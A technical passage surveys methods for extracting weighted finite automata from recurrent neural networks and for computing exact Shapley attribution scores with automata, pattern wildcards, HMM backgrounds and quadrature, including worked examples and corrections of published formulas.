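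For the main experiment, they generated random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states over 4 to 15 symbols. They trained networks to imitate these automata on 9,000 strings of at most 20 symbols, then extracted new automata from the networks. The networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks with gates that control what the hidden units retain. When the training strings were uniformly random, the search with M = 5 reached an average squared error of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, or a typical error of about 0.02 on outputs between 0 and 1. The regression gave no advantage in this case, since a plain breadth-first search through thousands of strings did slightly better, at 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, in about the same time.

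When certain patterns never occurred in the training strings, the search with M = 2 had the lowest average error of all the variants. Okudono and colleagues suggest that a small M keeps the search away from strings unlike any in training, where the network's behaviour is arbitrary and a counterexample may do more harm than good. They leave open how to choose M for a given problem.

The extracted automata were larger than necessary. They averaged 38.2 states when the originals had 20 states and 15 symbols, perhaps because they also fit the network's small errors. The extracted automata ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks. Extraction was slow, mainly because each string that survives the search adds one candidate for every symbol in the alphabet. With M = 5 and originals of 10 states, the average time rose from 338 seconds for 4 symbols to the limit of 10,000 seconds for 15.

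Another experiment used a function that no weighted automaton can compute, because its Hankel matrix has infinite rank. The function gives a string of digits and brackets the value 0 if the brackets don't balance and 1 − (1/2)ᴺ if they do, where N is the maximum nesting depth. In the rows for i opening brackets and the columns for j closing brackets, the matrix entries are non-zero only where i = j ≥ 1, so they form an infinite diagonal. From a network trained on this function, the search with M = 5 produced an automaton that recognises balanced brackets to depth one, and with M = 15 it produced one that recognises them to depth two.

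This truncation need not be so severe for strings of bounded length, although Okudono and colleagues regard it as an inevitable limit of weighted automata. A string of at most 20 symbols can nest at most ten deep, and an automaton that records the current depth and the greatest depth so far needs at most 66 states to compute the function exactly. So, at least for strings of that length, the extraction stopped at depth two because the search failed.

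### Clustering outputs, and the words that leave no trace

Neither method can handle the vocabulary of ordinary text. Clustering can, but it only approximates the network. Older clustering methods group the network's hidden vectors and turn each group into a state. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, group its outputs instead. They consider classifiers that give a probability for each class after every word. Their method needs those probabilities for all the training sentences, but no access to the hidden units.

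The method runs the network on the training sentences, records the class probabilities after each word, and uses k-means to group these records into a chosen number of clusters. Each cluster becomes a state, and one extra state serves as the start. The end weight of a state is the average of the class probabilities in its cluster, so the automaton returns one score per class. In the matrix for a word σ, entry (i, j) is the number of times reading σ moved the network from cluster i to cluster j, divided by the total for row i.

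The problem is that many rows sum to zero. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In a text of N words with m distinct ones, the median word then occurs about 2N/(m ln m) times. One of their datasets has 205,927 words and 20,317 distinct ones, which gives a median of about 2. With 40 clusters, a word that occurs twice can fill at most two of the 40 rows in its matrix. Across all the matrices, about 200,000 observed transitions have to determine over 32 million entries.

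Leaving an empty row at zero erases all the weight in that state when the word occurs. Filling it with equal probabilities avoids this but ignores the word's effect. Wei and colleagues instead add up the word's transition counts from all states, weighting each state by e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance between its average output and that of the state with the empty row. They scale the result to sum to β, the "reference rate", and assign the remaining 1 − β to staying in the same state, on the grounds that many words hardly change the output.

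The paper's example has three states and a word with transition counts (1, 3, 0) from state 1, (1, 1, 0) from state 2 and none from state 3. State 1 is closer to state 3 than state 2 is, so its counts get twice the weight. The weighted counts are 2 × (1, 3, 0) + (1, 1, 0) = (3, 7, 0), or (0.3, 0.7, 0) after scaling. With β = 0.5, the row for state 3 becomes (0.15, 0.35, 0.5).

Two further adjustments help a little. The first keeps a fixed fraction of the automaton's weight in the current state at every word, which preserves some earlier context. The second runs the network on copies of the training sentences with some words replaced by near-synonyms or an "unknown" marker, which supplies transitions for rare words.

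Wei and colleagues tested this on LSTM classifiers that sort news titles into seven topics or detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They used 40 clusters for the titles and 20 for the comments. Agreement is the share of test texts for which the automaton and the network choose the same class. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between the two models' class probabilities that is 0 when those probabilities are identical.

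| Treatment of empty rows | Titles: agreement | Titles: divergence | Comments: agreement | Comments: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 26% | 0.25 | 57% | 0.09 |
| Equal probabilities | 60% | 0.21 | 86% | 0.06 |
| Borrowed from similar states | 80% | 0.10 | 91% | 0.02 |
| Borrowed, with weight held back | 82% | 0.13 | 92% | 0.03 |
| The same, with altered sentences | 84% | 0.12 | 94% | 0.02 |

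The repair makes the largest difference of anything in the table, but the best automaton still disagrees with the network on about one title in six. Holding back weight raises agreement but makes the probabilities less accurate. It also provides only a weak form of memory: with 40% held back, as for the titles, the state distribution computed five words earlier directly contributes only about 0.6% of the current one. The whole procedure took 85 seconds for the titles and 315 seconds for the comments.

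Clustering also has a deeper limitation that more data cannot remove. It merges two beginnings when the network's outputs after them are similar, but a state must also determine how later symbols change the output. In the "ab" counter, the empty string and "a" both have value 0, yet a following "b" raises the count only after "a". A cluster that contains both beginnings must give "b" some average effect. Similarly, a classifier's output may barely change after the word "not", although "not" changes the effect of the next adjective. In the Hankel matrix, clustering compares the rows of two beginnings only in the column for the empty ending, whereas a correct automaton must reproduce every column.

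The matrices do carry information about the network. From them Wei and colleagues compute an influence score for each word and class, the average change in the class probability when the automaton reads the word:

influence(σ) = Σᵢ uᵢ Σⱼ A(σ)ᵢⱼ (ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

where uᵢ is how often state i occurs and ρᵢ is its average output. Unlike a Shapley score, this is one number for the word in general, not for its occurrence in a particular input. The highest scores for the health topic belong to words such as "disease" and "asthma", and for world news to "libyan" and "gaddafi".

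Checking whether the matrices predict how the network reacts is a better test than such lists. Wei and colleagues looked for pairs of words with similar standard word embeddings but different matrices, such as "exercise" and "sports". The network assigned "exercise helps her age swimmingly" to health with 98.9% probability, but when "sports" replaced "exercise", it assigned the sentence to sports with 92.7% probability. Replacing the most influential word of a title with an ordinary near-synonym misled the network 17% of the time. Choosing the substitute by its matrix raised this to 34%. A looser standard of similarity raised it to 44% but made some of the sentences less grammatical.

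### Fitting weights to a fixed structure

Distillation separates the choice of the automaton's states and transitions from the choice of their weights, while the other methods make both choices together. *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata* (Suresh, Roark and colleagues, 2021) takes the structure as given and finds the best weights. The network must be a probability model that can be sampled from, and the automaton must be deterministic, so that each prefix of a sequence leads to a single state.

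"Best" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p(w)/q(w)) over strings w drawn from the network, where p is the network's probability and q the automaton's. Both probabilities are products with one factor per symbol, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per symbol. Suresh and colleagues group these terms by the automaton's state. Let c(σ, i) be the expected number of times that the automaton reads σ in state i while processing one string from the network. The divergence is then a constant minus

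Σ c(σ, i) log q(σ | i), over all states i and symbols σ

and the best weights are simply q(σ | i) = c(σ, i) / Σ c(τ, i), with the sum over all symbols τ. So each state gets the average of the network's predictions over all the beginnings that lead to it, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose two beginnings with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 lead to the same state, and the network predicts "a" next with probability 0.9 after one and 0.5 after the other. The state's weight for "a" is (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5)/0.4 = 0.8.

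An LSTM has no finite list of states to sum over, so Suresh and colleagues estimate the counts from sampled strings. At each position in a string, they add the network's full distribution over the next symbol to the counts, rather than counting only the sampled symbol. This makes better use of each sample.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 words, giving every state its own transition for each word would take too much memory. The automaton therefore has failure transitions, which it follows only when the current state has no transition for the next word. These lead to a state that encodes less of the history. With failure transitions, the weights of different states affect one another, and the simple formula no longer applies. Suresh and colleagues use an iterative procedure that converges but may not reach the best solution. Writing such an automaton as matrices requires an entry for every word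 that a state can read after following failure transitions, so the constructions needed for attribution lose much of the memory saving.

Their main experiment used an LSTM with two layers of 1,024 units, trained on 132 million words of English broadcast news. They took the automaton's structure from a trigram model cut down to 2 million word sequences. Each state in this model records at most the last two words. They repeated the experiment on Polish text from the European Parliament. The table gives perplexity on test text, which here is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among.

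| Model | English | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram model trained on the text | 144.4 | 185.5 |
| Trigram model trained on LSTM samples | 151.8 | 189.3 |
| Distilled, structure from the text | 140.8 | 181.4 |
| Distilled, structure from LSTM samples | 143.9 | 177.0 |

The distilled automata are better than the ordinary trigram models in both languages. But in English, distillation closes only about 3% of the gap, measured in bits per word, between the trigram model and the LSTM that the automaton is supposed to imitate. The LSTM has a perplexity of 60.5.

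Better weights would not help much. When Suresh and colleagues fitted the weights to the test text itself, the same structure only reached a perplexity of 121.1, so no method can do better with it if their procedure found the optimum. When they took the structure from the test text and the weights from the LSTM, perplexity fell to 81 with 11 million word sequences. They conclude that the structure causes most of the shortfall. That seems right, although nobody could build the structure taken from the test text in advance, because it contains that text's word sequences. A trigram structure cannot capture any dependence that reaches back more than two words, whatever its weights.

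Distillation looks more promising where an application dictates the automaton's structure. Suresh and colleagues give the example of an automaton that accepts the phrases people use to set an alarm, with weights from a general language model. If the language model is itself an automaton, the normalised product of the two gives the exact distribution over those phrases, but the product can be much larger than either automaton. Distillation keeps the small phrase automaton's states and approximates the distribution.

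### Trading accuracy for size

Exact attribution takes more computation as the automaton grows, so a smaller automaton may be worth a small error. Exact minimisation only removes states that are unnecessary for computing the function. Approximate minimisation goes further and searches for the best automaton below a given size.

One way to do this is to truncate the singular value decomposition. This gives the rank-r matrix closest to the block H in total squared error, but that matrix is generally no longer a block of any Hankel matrix, so the best approximation of the block need not give the best small automaton. In the "ab" example, the string "ab" fills three cells of the block: ε followed by ab, a followed by b, and ab followed by ε. All three should be 1. After truncation to rank 2 they are 0.80, 1.05 and 0.80, and the two-state automaton assigns "ab" the value 0.57.

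For deterministic automata, Suresh and colleagues shrink the structure first and then refit the weights. They started from an automaton that spells out every word of the broadcast news corpus letter by letter, with 820,000 transitions. Exact minimisation reduced it to 378,000. They then merged all states that allow the same continuations, ignoring the weights, and distilled the original probabilities onto the result. This left 283,000 transitions, and encoding the test text took 1.560 bits per character, up from 1.557.

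Refitting the weights also improves automata that have already been pruned. Cutting the trigram model to 250,000 word sequences by the standard greedy method raised its perplexity from 144.4 to 205.7, and refitting then lowered it to 198.3. With 1.5 million sequences, refitting lowered perplexity by only 0.6, so the choice of weights matters most when the automaton is small.

### Transformers

All of these experiments used recurrent networks, which carry a single hidden vector from one symbol to the next. A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a separate vector for every position and can use all of them when processing later positions. Spectral extraction and distillation still work on transformers because they only use the network's outputs. Clustering class probabilities also works if the transformer can produce them after each word. The regression of Okudono and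 colleagues is harder to apply because it needs one vector that determines how the network will respond to any continuation, and the vector at a transformer's last position may not contain all the information that later positions will use.

Some trained networks have no small equivalent automaton to extract. A transformer's attention takes weighted averages over positions. When the weights are equal, a single attention layer can compute the fraction of symbols that are "a". For i copies of "a" followed by j copies of "b", this fraction is i/(i + j). Dividing row i of the corresponding part of the Hankel matrix by i gives the entries 1/(i + j), which form the Hilbert matrix again, so no weighted automaton computes the fraction for strings of every length. For strings of one fixed length, the fraction is a count divided by a constant, which an automaton can compute with two states.

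Attention weights normally depend on the symbols, and then fixing the length is less of a help. In a simple version that ignores the order of the symbols, the layer computes

Σ e^a(wᵢ) g(wᵢ) / Σ e^a(wᵢ), with both sums over all positions i

where a(σ) says how much attention the symbol σ attracts and g(σ) is the value it contributes. A two-state automaton computes the numerator and another computes the denominator, but their ratio is not in general the value of any small automaton. One construction that always works is to record how often each symbol has occurred, which for strings of n symbols over an alphabet of k takes at most (n + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ states. For 20 symbols over {a, b} that is 21. For a DNA sequence of 100 letters it is already more than a million.

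## Writing coalitions as patterns with wildcards

An automaton reads strings, but the Shapley formula sums over sets of positions. Marzouk and de la Higuera therefore write each coalition as a string, keeping the input's symbols at the coalition's positions and putting # everywhere else. For the input aab, the coalition {1, 3} becomes a#b. Such a string is a pattern, and # is a wildcard that stands for any symbol.

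The language of a pattern p, written L(p), is the set of strings of the same length that agree with p wherever p has an ordinary symbol. The language of a#b is {aab, abb}. Over an alphabet of k symbols, a pattern with h wildcards matches kʰ strings. The input aab has eight patterns:

| Kept positions | Pattern | Wildcards | Matching strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | ### | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | a## | 2 | 4 |
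| 2 | #a# | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | ##b | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 2 | aa# | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 3 | a#b | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 3 | #ab | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | aab | 0 | 1 |

A pattern records which positions are kept and which symbols they hold, so a machine that reads a#b needs no separate copy of the input. (A single pattern can also serve as an explanation if the model gives every matching string the same label.) But most strings over the extended alphabet are not patterns of the input. Of the 27 strings of length three over {a, b, #}, 19 don't match aab, such as b##, and a sum over the coalitions of aab has to give them a weight of zero.

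### Reading a pattern with an ordinary automaton

A weighted automaton can read patterns once the wildcard has a matrix, the sum of A(σ) over all symbols σ. This is the same matrix that gives the total weight. With it, the automaton's value on a pattern is the sum of its values on all matching strings.

As the "ab" counter reads a#b, its row vector goes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), then to (2, 1, 1), and finally to (2, 0, 2). The value is 2, which is f(aab) + f(abb). Dividing by 2, the number of matching strings, gives 1, the value of the coalition {1, 3} under the uniform background.

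This is a projection through a one-state transducer that gives a string and a pattern the value 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Marzouk and de la Higuera use this transducer in their construction for conditional scores. If the automaton is an HMM instead of the counter, the same projection gives the probability that the background produces a matching string.

### Filling wildcards and changing one position

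Baseline and interventional scores need an operation that replaces wildcards with particular symbols. Let fill(p, z) be the string obtained from p by replacing each # with the symbol at the same position in z. For example, fill(a#b, bbb) = abb. The three value functions then become functions of a pattern:

- baseline: v(p) = f(fill(p, r)), where r is the reference string
- interventional: v(p) = E[ f(fill(p, z)) ], where z follows the background distribution
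- conditional: v(p) = E[ f(z) | z is in L(p) ]

Marzouk and colleagues call the filling operation "do" and give it the input w as a third argument. Their version uses the pattern only to find the wildcards and takes the kept symbols from w. In their example, the pattern is 0#0#, the filler is 1100 and the input is 1111, so the result is 1110, whereas fill would give 0100. The results differ only because 1111 doesn't match 0#0#. The two operations always give the same result for patterns that match the input, and other patterns get zero weight anyway.

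Taking the kept symbols from the pattern makes the automaton smaller. An automaton with three tapes can check whether u = fill(p, z) by reading p, z and u in step. At each position, u must match the filler's symbol if the pattern has a wildcard there, and the pattern's symbol otherwise. This rule is the same at every position, so the automaton needs only one state. The version that looks symbols up in w must track its position, which takes n + 1 states for an input of n symbols.

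The Shapley formula also compares each coalition with and without position i, which means changing one position of a pattern. Both papers call this operation "swap" but define it in opposite ways. In the 2024 paper, it replaces a symbol with a wildcard, so swapping position 3 of ##00#1 gives ###0#1. In the 2025 paper, it puts a symbol at the chosen position, so swapping a 1 into position 2 of 0#0# gives 010#. From here on, swap(p, σ, i) puts the symbol σ at position i of the pattern p, as in the 2025 paper, and erase(p, i) puts a wildcard there.

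Inserting suits the usual form of the Shapley formula, which starts from the coalitions without i. In pattern form, the score of position i is the weighted sum of

v(swap(p, wᵢ, i)) − v(p)

over the patterns p of w that have a wildcard at position i. An automaton can insert and fill in a single pass. It follows the filling rule at every position except i, where it requires u to contain wᵢ whatever the pattern has there. It only needs to count as far as position i, so i + 1 states are enough.

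### An automaton for the coalitions

There are exponentially many patterns to sum over, but a small automaton can recognise them. Suppose it should accept exactly the patterns of w that have h wildcards. While reading a pattern, it only has to remember how many symbols it has read and how many of them were wildcards. Its states are therefore pairs (l, e), with l from 0 to n and e from 0 to h, and it starts in (0, 0). From (l, e) it has at most two transitions:

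- on #, it moves to (l + 1, e + 1), provided that e < h
- on the input's next symbol, it moves to (l + 1, e)

Any other symbol ends the run with value 0. The automaton accepts in state (n, h).

For aab and h = 1, the pattern a#b takes the automaton through (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 1), where it accepts. The pattern ##b fails at its second wildcard, and b#b fails at once because the input begins with "a". (The transitions printed in the 2024 paper leave out the states in which e has already reached h. Taken literally, they would reject every pattern that doesn't end in a wildcard, so for h = 1 only aa# would survive. The 2025 paper includes the missing transitions.)

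The automaton has (n + 1)(h + 1) states. For an input of 20 symbols and patterns with 10 wildcards, 231 states cover 184,756 patterns. For 100 symbols and 50 wildcards, 5,151 states cover about 10²⁹ patterns. The number of states stays small because whether the automaton should accept a pattern depends only on the symbols still to be read and on two counts, the number of symbols read so far and the number of those that were wildcards. Patterns with the same two counts therefore share a state.

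### Adding the Shapley weights

Since Shapley weights depend only on the size of the coalition, they can be written in terms of the number of wildcards. A coalition S without position i has n − h members if its pattern has h wildcards. Substituting this into |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! gives

weight(h) = (h − 1)! (n − h)! / n!

For the third symbol of aab, the relevant patterns are those with a wildcard in third place:

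| Pattern | Wildcards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| ### | 3 | 2! × 0! / 3! = 1/3 |
| a## | 2 | 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6 |
| #a# | 2 | 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6 |
| aa# | 1 | 0! × 2! / 3! = 1/3 |

These match the weights in the original calculation and add up to 1. In general, for each h from 1 to n, the patterns with h wildcards, one of them at position i, have a total weight of 1/n. So the weights are the probabilities of choosing each pattern if we first pick the number of wildcards uniformly and then pick uniformly among these patterns with that number.

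Marzouk and colleagues give the right formula, but their description of the result as the uniform distribution over coalitions that exclude i is misleading. Giving each of the four patterns above a weight of 1/4 would define a different score, the Banzhaf value. In the running example, both scores are 3/8 for the final "b" of aab. They coincide whenever a model only adds up effects of single positions and pairs of positions, as the "ab" counter does. They differ for a model that returns 1 on aab and 0 on everything else, with bba as the reference string. Only the full coalition then has a non-zero value. Each position's Shapley score is 1/3, and the three scores add up to 1, as efficiency requires. With equal weights, each position gets 1/4, and the scores add up to only 3/4.

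To build the weights into an automaton, Marzouk and colleagues construct one automaton for each number of wildcards, allow only # at position i, scale each automaton and add them up. The sum has about n³ states. A single automaton can assign the same weights with fewer states. In this automaton, e runs up to n, only # is allowed at position i, and the state (n, h) has the end weight (h − 1)! (n − h)! / n! for every h from 1 to n. On a##, for example, it passes through (1, 0) and (2, 1) to (3, 2), where the end weight is 1/6.

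For 20 symbols, the sum of separate automata has 8,820 states and the single automaton has at most 230 that it can ever reach. Both are polynomial, which is all the theorem needs, and Marzouk and colleagues leave optimisations of their algorithms to later work. But projection multiplies sizes, so anyone who wants to run the method should care about the difference. (The states only record the position because an automaton uses the same matrices at every step. If the matrices could vary with the position, the wildcard count alone would be enough, and n + 1 states would do.)

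### The sum over coalition sizes

Marzouk and de la Higuera arrange the formula differently, grouping the patterns by size, averaging within each group, and erasing position i instead of inserting it. The weights they print for the groups appear to be wrong, so they are worth deriving.

Take a coalition S without i and add i to it. If the larger coalition has m members, S has m − 1, and the Shapley weight is (m − 1)! (n − m)! / n!. The input has n! / (m! (n − m)!) patterns with m kept symbols. The weight is therefore 1/m divided by the number of such patterns, which turns the sum within each group into an average:

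φ(i) = Σ (1/m) × average of [ v(p) − v(erase(p, i)) ], for m from 1 to n

where the average runs over all patterns p of w with m kept symbols. Some of these already have a wildcard at position i. Erasing it again changes nothing, so they contribute zero, but they still count in the denominator of the average.

For the third symbol of aab, the formula gives the following terms, with the differences in the order of the patterns in the first table:

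| Kept symbols m | Differences | Average | Weight 1/m | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1/4 | 1/12 | 1 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 0, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The terms add up to 3/8, as they should.

The version of the paper that Marzouk and de la Higuera posted on 24 May 2024 divides by the number of wildcards, n − m, instead of the number of kept symbols, m. Its sum also stops at m = n − 1, which omits the full coalition. For the third symbol of aab, this gives 1/2 × 1/12 + 1 × 1/4 = 7/24. The other two scores happen to be correct, at 1/8 and 0, so the total is 5/12, but efficiency requires 1/2. For an input with a single symbol, the printed sum has no terms, so the symbol would score zero under any model.

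The slip seems to start in the paper's statement of the Shapley formula, which applies the weight for a coalition without i to coalitions that contain i. For the full coalition, that weight includes the factorial of −1, which is undefined. This may be why the sum stops one term early. The 2025 paper states the formula correctly.

The 2024 theorem still holds despite the error, because its proof only requires the score to be a weighted sum of polynomially many averages, each computable in polynomial time. The corrected sum has n such terms instead of n − 1, and the extra term is easy to compute because it is f(w) minus the value of a single pattern with one wildcard. However, anyone who implements the printed formula will get wrong scores.

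With the weights corrected, grouping by size reduces the number of averages to compute when every position needs a score. The average of v(p) over the patterns with m kept symbols doesn't depend on i, so it has to be computed only once for each m. Only the averages after erasing have to be computed for every i and m. Scoring all n positions therefore takes n + n² averages, instead of the 2n² needed if both parts were recomputed for each position.

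## Computing baseline and interventional scores

With coalitions written as patterns, the interventional score of position i is a sum over patterns and background strings:

φ(i) = Σ weight(p) g(z) [ f(fill(swap(p, wᵢ, i), z)) − f(fill(p, z)) ]

The sum runs over every pattern p of the input w that has a wildcard at position i, and over every string z of the same length n. The Shapley weight of the pattern is weight(p), and g(z) is the probability of z under the background. The bracketed term is the change in output when the symbol at i is added to the pattern and z fills the remaining wildcards.

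Marzouk and colleagues proved in 2025 that this sum is tractable when f is a weighted automaton and the background is an HMM. The theorem also covers baseline scores and the global version of each score, which is its average over random inputs.

### Summing out one string at a time

The proof combines the automata from the previous section by projection. One three-tape machine checks whether a string u equals fill(p, z), and another does the same after inserting the input's symbol at position i. The computation then has three steps.

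1. Project the model f through each machine along the tape of u, and subtract one result from the other. For any p and z only one string u has a non-zero value, so the sum over u just evaluates f on the filled string. This leaves an automaton with two tapes, whose value on (p, z) is the bracket in the formula.
2. Project the background along the tape of z. The remaining automaton reads only a pattern, and its value is v(swap(p, wᵢ, i)) − v(p).
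3. Project the automaton for the coalition weights along the pattern tape, which leaves the number φ(i).

For the third symbol of aab, take the pattern a## and the background string baa. The filled string is aaa without the third symbol and aab with it, so the bracket is 1. Of the eight background strings, only aaa and baa give a change, so under the uniform background step 2 returns 1/4 for this pattern. Step 3 adds up the four patterns:

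| Pattern | Change in value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ### | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| a## | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/24 |
| #a# | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| aa# | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The total is 3/8, as before.

The method never divides by a probability, because g(z) is the same whatever the pattern keeps.

For baseline scores, Marzouk and colleagues replace the background with an HMM that produces the reference string r with certainty. It has one state for each of the n symbols of r, plus a last state that emits random symbols forever. The last state is needed because their HMMs generate infinite strings. Everything else stays the same.

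### What the construction costs

Suppose the model has s states and the background HMM has t. The paper's machines then have these sizes:

| Automaton | Tapes | States |
|---|---|---|
| Model | string | s |
| Background | string | t |
| Filling | pattern, background string, filled string | n + 1 |
| Inserting and filling | pattern, background string, filled string | n + 1 |
| Coalition weights | pattern | n(n + 1)² |

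Projection multiplies state counts and subtraction adds them, so the last step works with 2st × n(n + 1)³ states. For the "ab" counter with an input of 20 symbols and a one-state background, this comes to 1,111,320 states. Multiplying a row by a full matrix of this size 20 times takes about 2.5 × 10¹³ multiplications. The full table for 20 symbols over {a, b} has only 3.5 billion terms, so a literal implementation with full matrices would be slower than brute force.

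This doesn't affect the theorem, which only establishes polynomial time, and Marzouk and colleagues say that some of the polynomial factors could be improved. Two changes from the previous section greatly reduce the number of states. The first takes the kept symbols from the pattern, which reduces the filling machine to one state and the inserting machine to i + 1. The second uses a single automaton with at most 230 states to assign all the coalition weights. With both changes, the last step needs at most 15,180 states for the same input.

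Most of the remaining computation is unnecessary, because nearly all the entries in these matrices are zero and many of the states only record a position that the algorithm already tracks. Allowing the matrices to differ from one position to the next reduces the chain of projections to a single short product.

### The same score as one matrix product

Let the model have start vector α, end vector β and matrices A(σ), and let the HMM have start vector π and matrices H(σ). Running them side by side gives N = st joint states. The value of a coalition S is then

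v(S) = (α ⊗ π) X₁ X₂ … Xₙ (β ⊗ **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, and Xⱼ is one of two matrices:

- if position j is in S, Xⱼ = Fⱼ = A(wⱼ) ⊗ (sum of H(σ) over all symbols σ)
- if it isn't, Xⱼ = M = sum of A(σ) ⊗ H(σ) over all symbols σ

At a kept position, the model reads the input's symbol and the HMM emits a symbol that is ignored, so the HMM's matrices are summed separately. At a missing position, the model reads the symbol that the HMM emits, so the two matrices share the symbol σ. The HMM also runs through the kept positions, which preserves the dependence between fillers on either side of them.

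Adding position i to a coalition replaces M by Fᵢ at that position and leaves the other factors alone. The change in value is therefore the same product with Fᵢ − M at position i. What remains is to add up these products over all coalitions of each size, and a polynomial does this without listing them. Put M + xFⱼ at every position j other than i:

P(x) = (α ⊗ π) (M + xF₁) … (Fᵢ − M) … (M + xFₙ) (β ⊗ **1**)

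Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every coalition without i, and the power of x counts its members. The coefficient cₘ of xᵐ is thus the sum of the changes in value over all coalitions of m positions, and the score is

φ(i) = Σ [ m! (n − m − 1)! / n! ] cₘ, for m from 0 to n − 1

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) uses the same polynomial for a wider class of models. The polynomial is also close to the one in the proof by Van den Broeck and colleagues, but it allows dependent fillers.

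For aab and the uniform background, the HMM has one state and both of its matrices are the number 1/2. So N = 3, Fⱼ is simply A(wⱼ), and M is the average of A(a) and A(b):

| | M | F₃ − M |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1/2, 0 | 0, −1/2, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0, 1/2 | 0, 0, 1/2 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

To score the third symbol, start with the row (1, 0, 0). Multiplying by M + xA(a) for the first position gives

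(1 + x, 1/2 + x, 0)

and multiplying by it again for the second gives

(1 + 2x + x², 1/2 + (3/2)x + x², 1/4 + (1/2)x)

The matrix F₃ − M then moves half of the second entry into the third, which the end vector picks out:

P(x) = 0.25 + 0.75x + 0.5x²

With the Shapley weights, the score is 0.25/3 + 0.75/6 + 0.5/3 = 3/8.

If the background has dependent positions, only the matrices change. Suppose the background produces aaa or bbb with probability 1/2 each. A two-state HMM can produce this distribution by picking a state at the start and staying there, and the counter then has six joint states. For the third symbol, the coefficients are 1/2, 1 and 1/2, and the score is 1/2. The first two symbols score 1/4 each. These scores are the averages of the baseline scores for aaa and bbb, as they should be. They add up to 1 because neither background string contains "ab".

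After j positions, the row holds polynomials with at most j + 1 coefficients. The next step multiplies each N-entry row of coefficients by two N × N matrices. Over the whole string, one score takes about n²N² multiplications, plus the work of building the matrices, which is at most proportional to kN² for an alphabet of k symbols. For a 20-symbol string and a one-state background, the counter needs about 3,600 multiplications. The power of x replaces the coalition automaton in tracking how many symbols a pattern keeps.

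Baseline scores take even less computation. With a reference string r, the missing positions use A(rⱼ) instead of M, no HMM is needed, and N falls to s. A position where the input and the reference agree scores zero without further computation, because its two matrices cancel.

This suggests that when the background is a finite dataset, it is better to compute the baseline scores for each string separately and average them. Marzouk and colleagues instead convert the dataset into an HMM with a state for every prefix that occurs in it. A thousand strings of 20 symbols over {a, b} can have about 12,000 prefixes, which would give the counter about 36,000 joint states. Averaging the scores of the separate strings takes only about 3.6 million multiplications per position.

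### All positions at once

Repeating the calculation for every position would take about n³N² multiplications, but the products for different positions share most of their factors. *QuadraSHAP*, discussed below, exploits this overlap, which is easier when x is a number instead of a variable.

The theorem that allows this goes back to Guillermo Owen. In the form that *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives, it concerns a random coalition that each of the other positions joins independently with probability x. Average the change that position i makes to such a coalition, then average over x from 0 to 1, and the result is the Shapley score. The weights come out right because

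∫ xᵐ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ dx = m! (n − m − 1)! / n!, with x from 0 to 1

For an automaton, the inner average is a single matrix product that uses the matrix (1 − x)M + xFⱼ at every position j other than i. For the third symbol of aab, this average is (1 + x)/4, and its integral from x = 0 to 1 is 3/8. Setting x = 1/2 instead of integrating gives every coalition the same weight, which produces the Banzhaf value.

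The average is a polynomial in x of degree at most n − 1, so a computer can integrate it exactly from a few values. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a weighted sum of the polynomial's values at specific points. With q points, this is exact for polynomials of degree up to 2q − 1, so n/2 points, rounded up, are enough for n positions. For aab, the two points are about 0.211 and 0.789, where the polynomial is about 0.303 and 0.447. The integral is the average of these two values, 0.375.

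At each point, one pass from the left stores the row after every position, and one pass from the right stores the column before every position. Inserting Fᵢ − M between the row and the column that meet at i gives the value for that position. This takes about 3nN² multiplications per point, and 1.5n²N² for all n scores. Scoring every symbol takes only about one and a half times as much work as scoring one symbol with coefficients. For a DNA sequence of 100 letters, a model with 50 states and an HMM with 10, computing all the scores takes just under 4 billion multiplications, which is not much for a modern computer.

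Mohammadi and colleagues developed their method for product games, in which the value of a coalition is a product of one number per member. This is the case N = 1, where the matrices are plain numbers. On a survival model with 396,065 features, they computed exact scores for all features in about five minutes on a GPU. They also derived an error bound from the factors, which can be used to determine in advance how many points a given accuracy requires. When they allowed an error of 10⁻⁶ per score, the average time fell to 0.36 seconds.

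Heidari and colleagues instead evaluate P(x) at n points and solve a linear system for its coefficients. Mohammadi and colleagues object that such systems can greatly amplify rounding errors. Heidari and colleagues choose their points and their solver to limit this amplification, but quadrature avoids the problem because it doesn't compute the coefficients.

The matrix product avoids it too, since it carries the coefficients along from the start. But they can get very large. With 100 symbols, the largest sums involve about 5 × 10²⁸ coalitions each, and the matching weight is about 2 × 10⁻³¹. A safer version carries averages instead of sums. Let aⱼ(m) be the average row over all coalitions that keep m of the first j positions, not counting position i. Then

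aⱼ(m) = [ (j − m)/j ] aⱼ₋₁(m) M + [ m/j ] aⱼ₋₁(m − 1) Fⱼ

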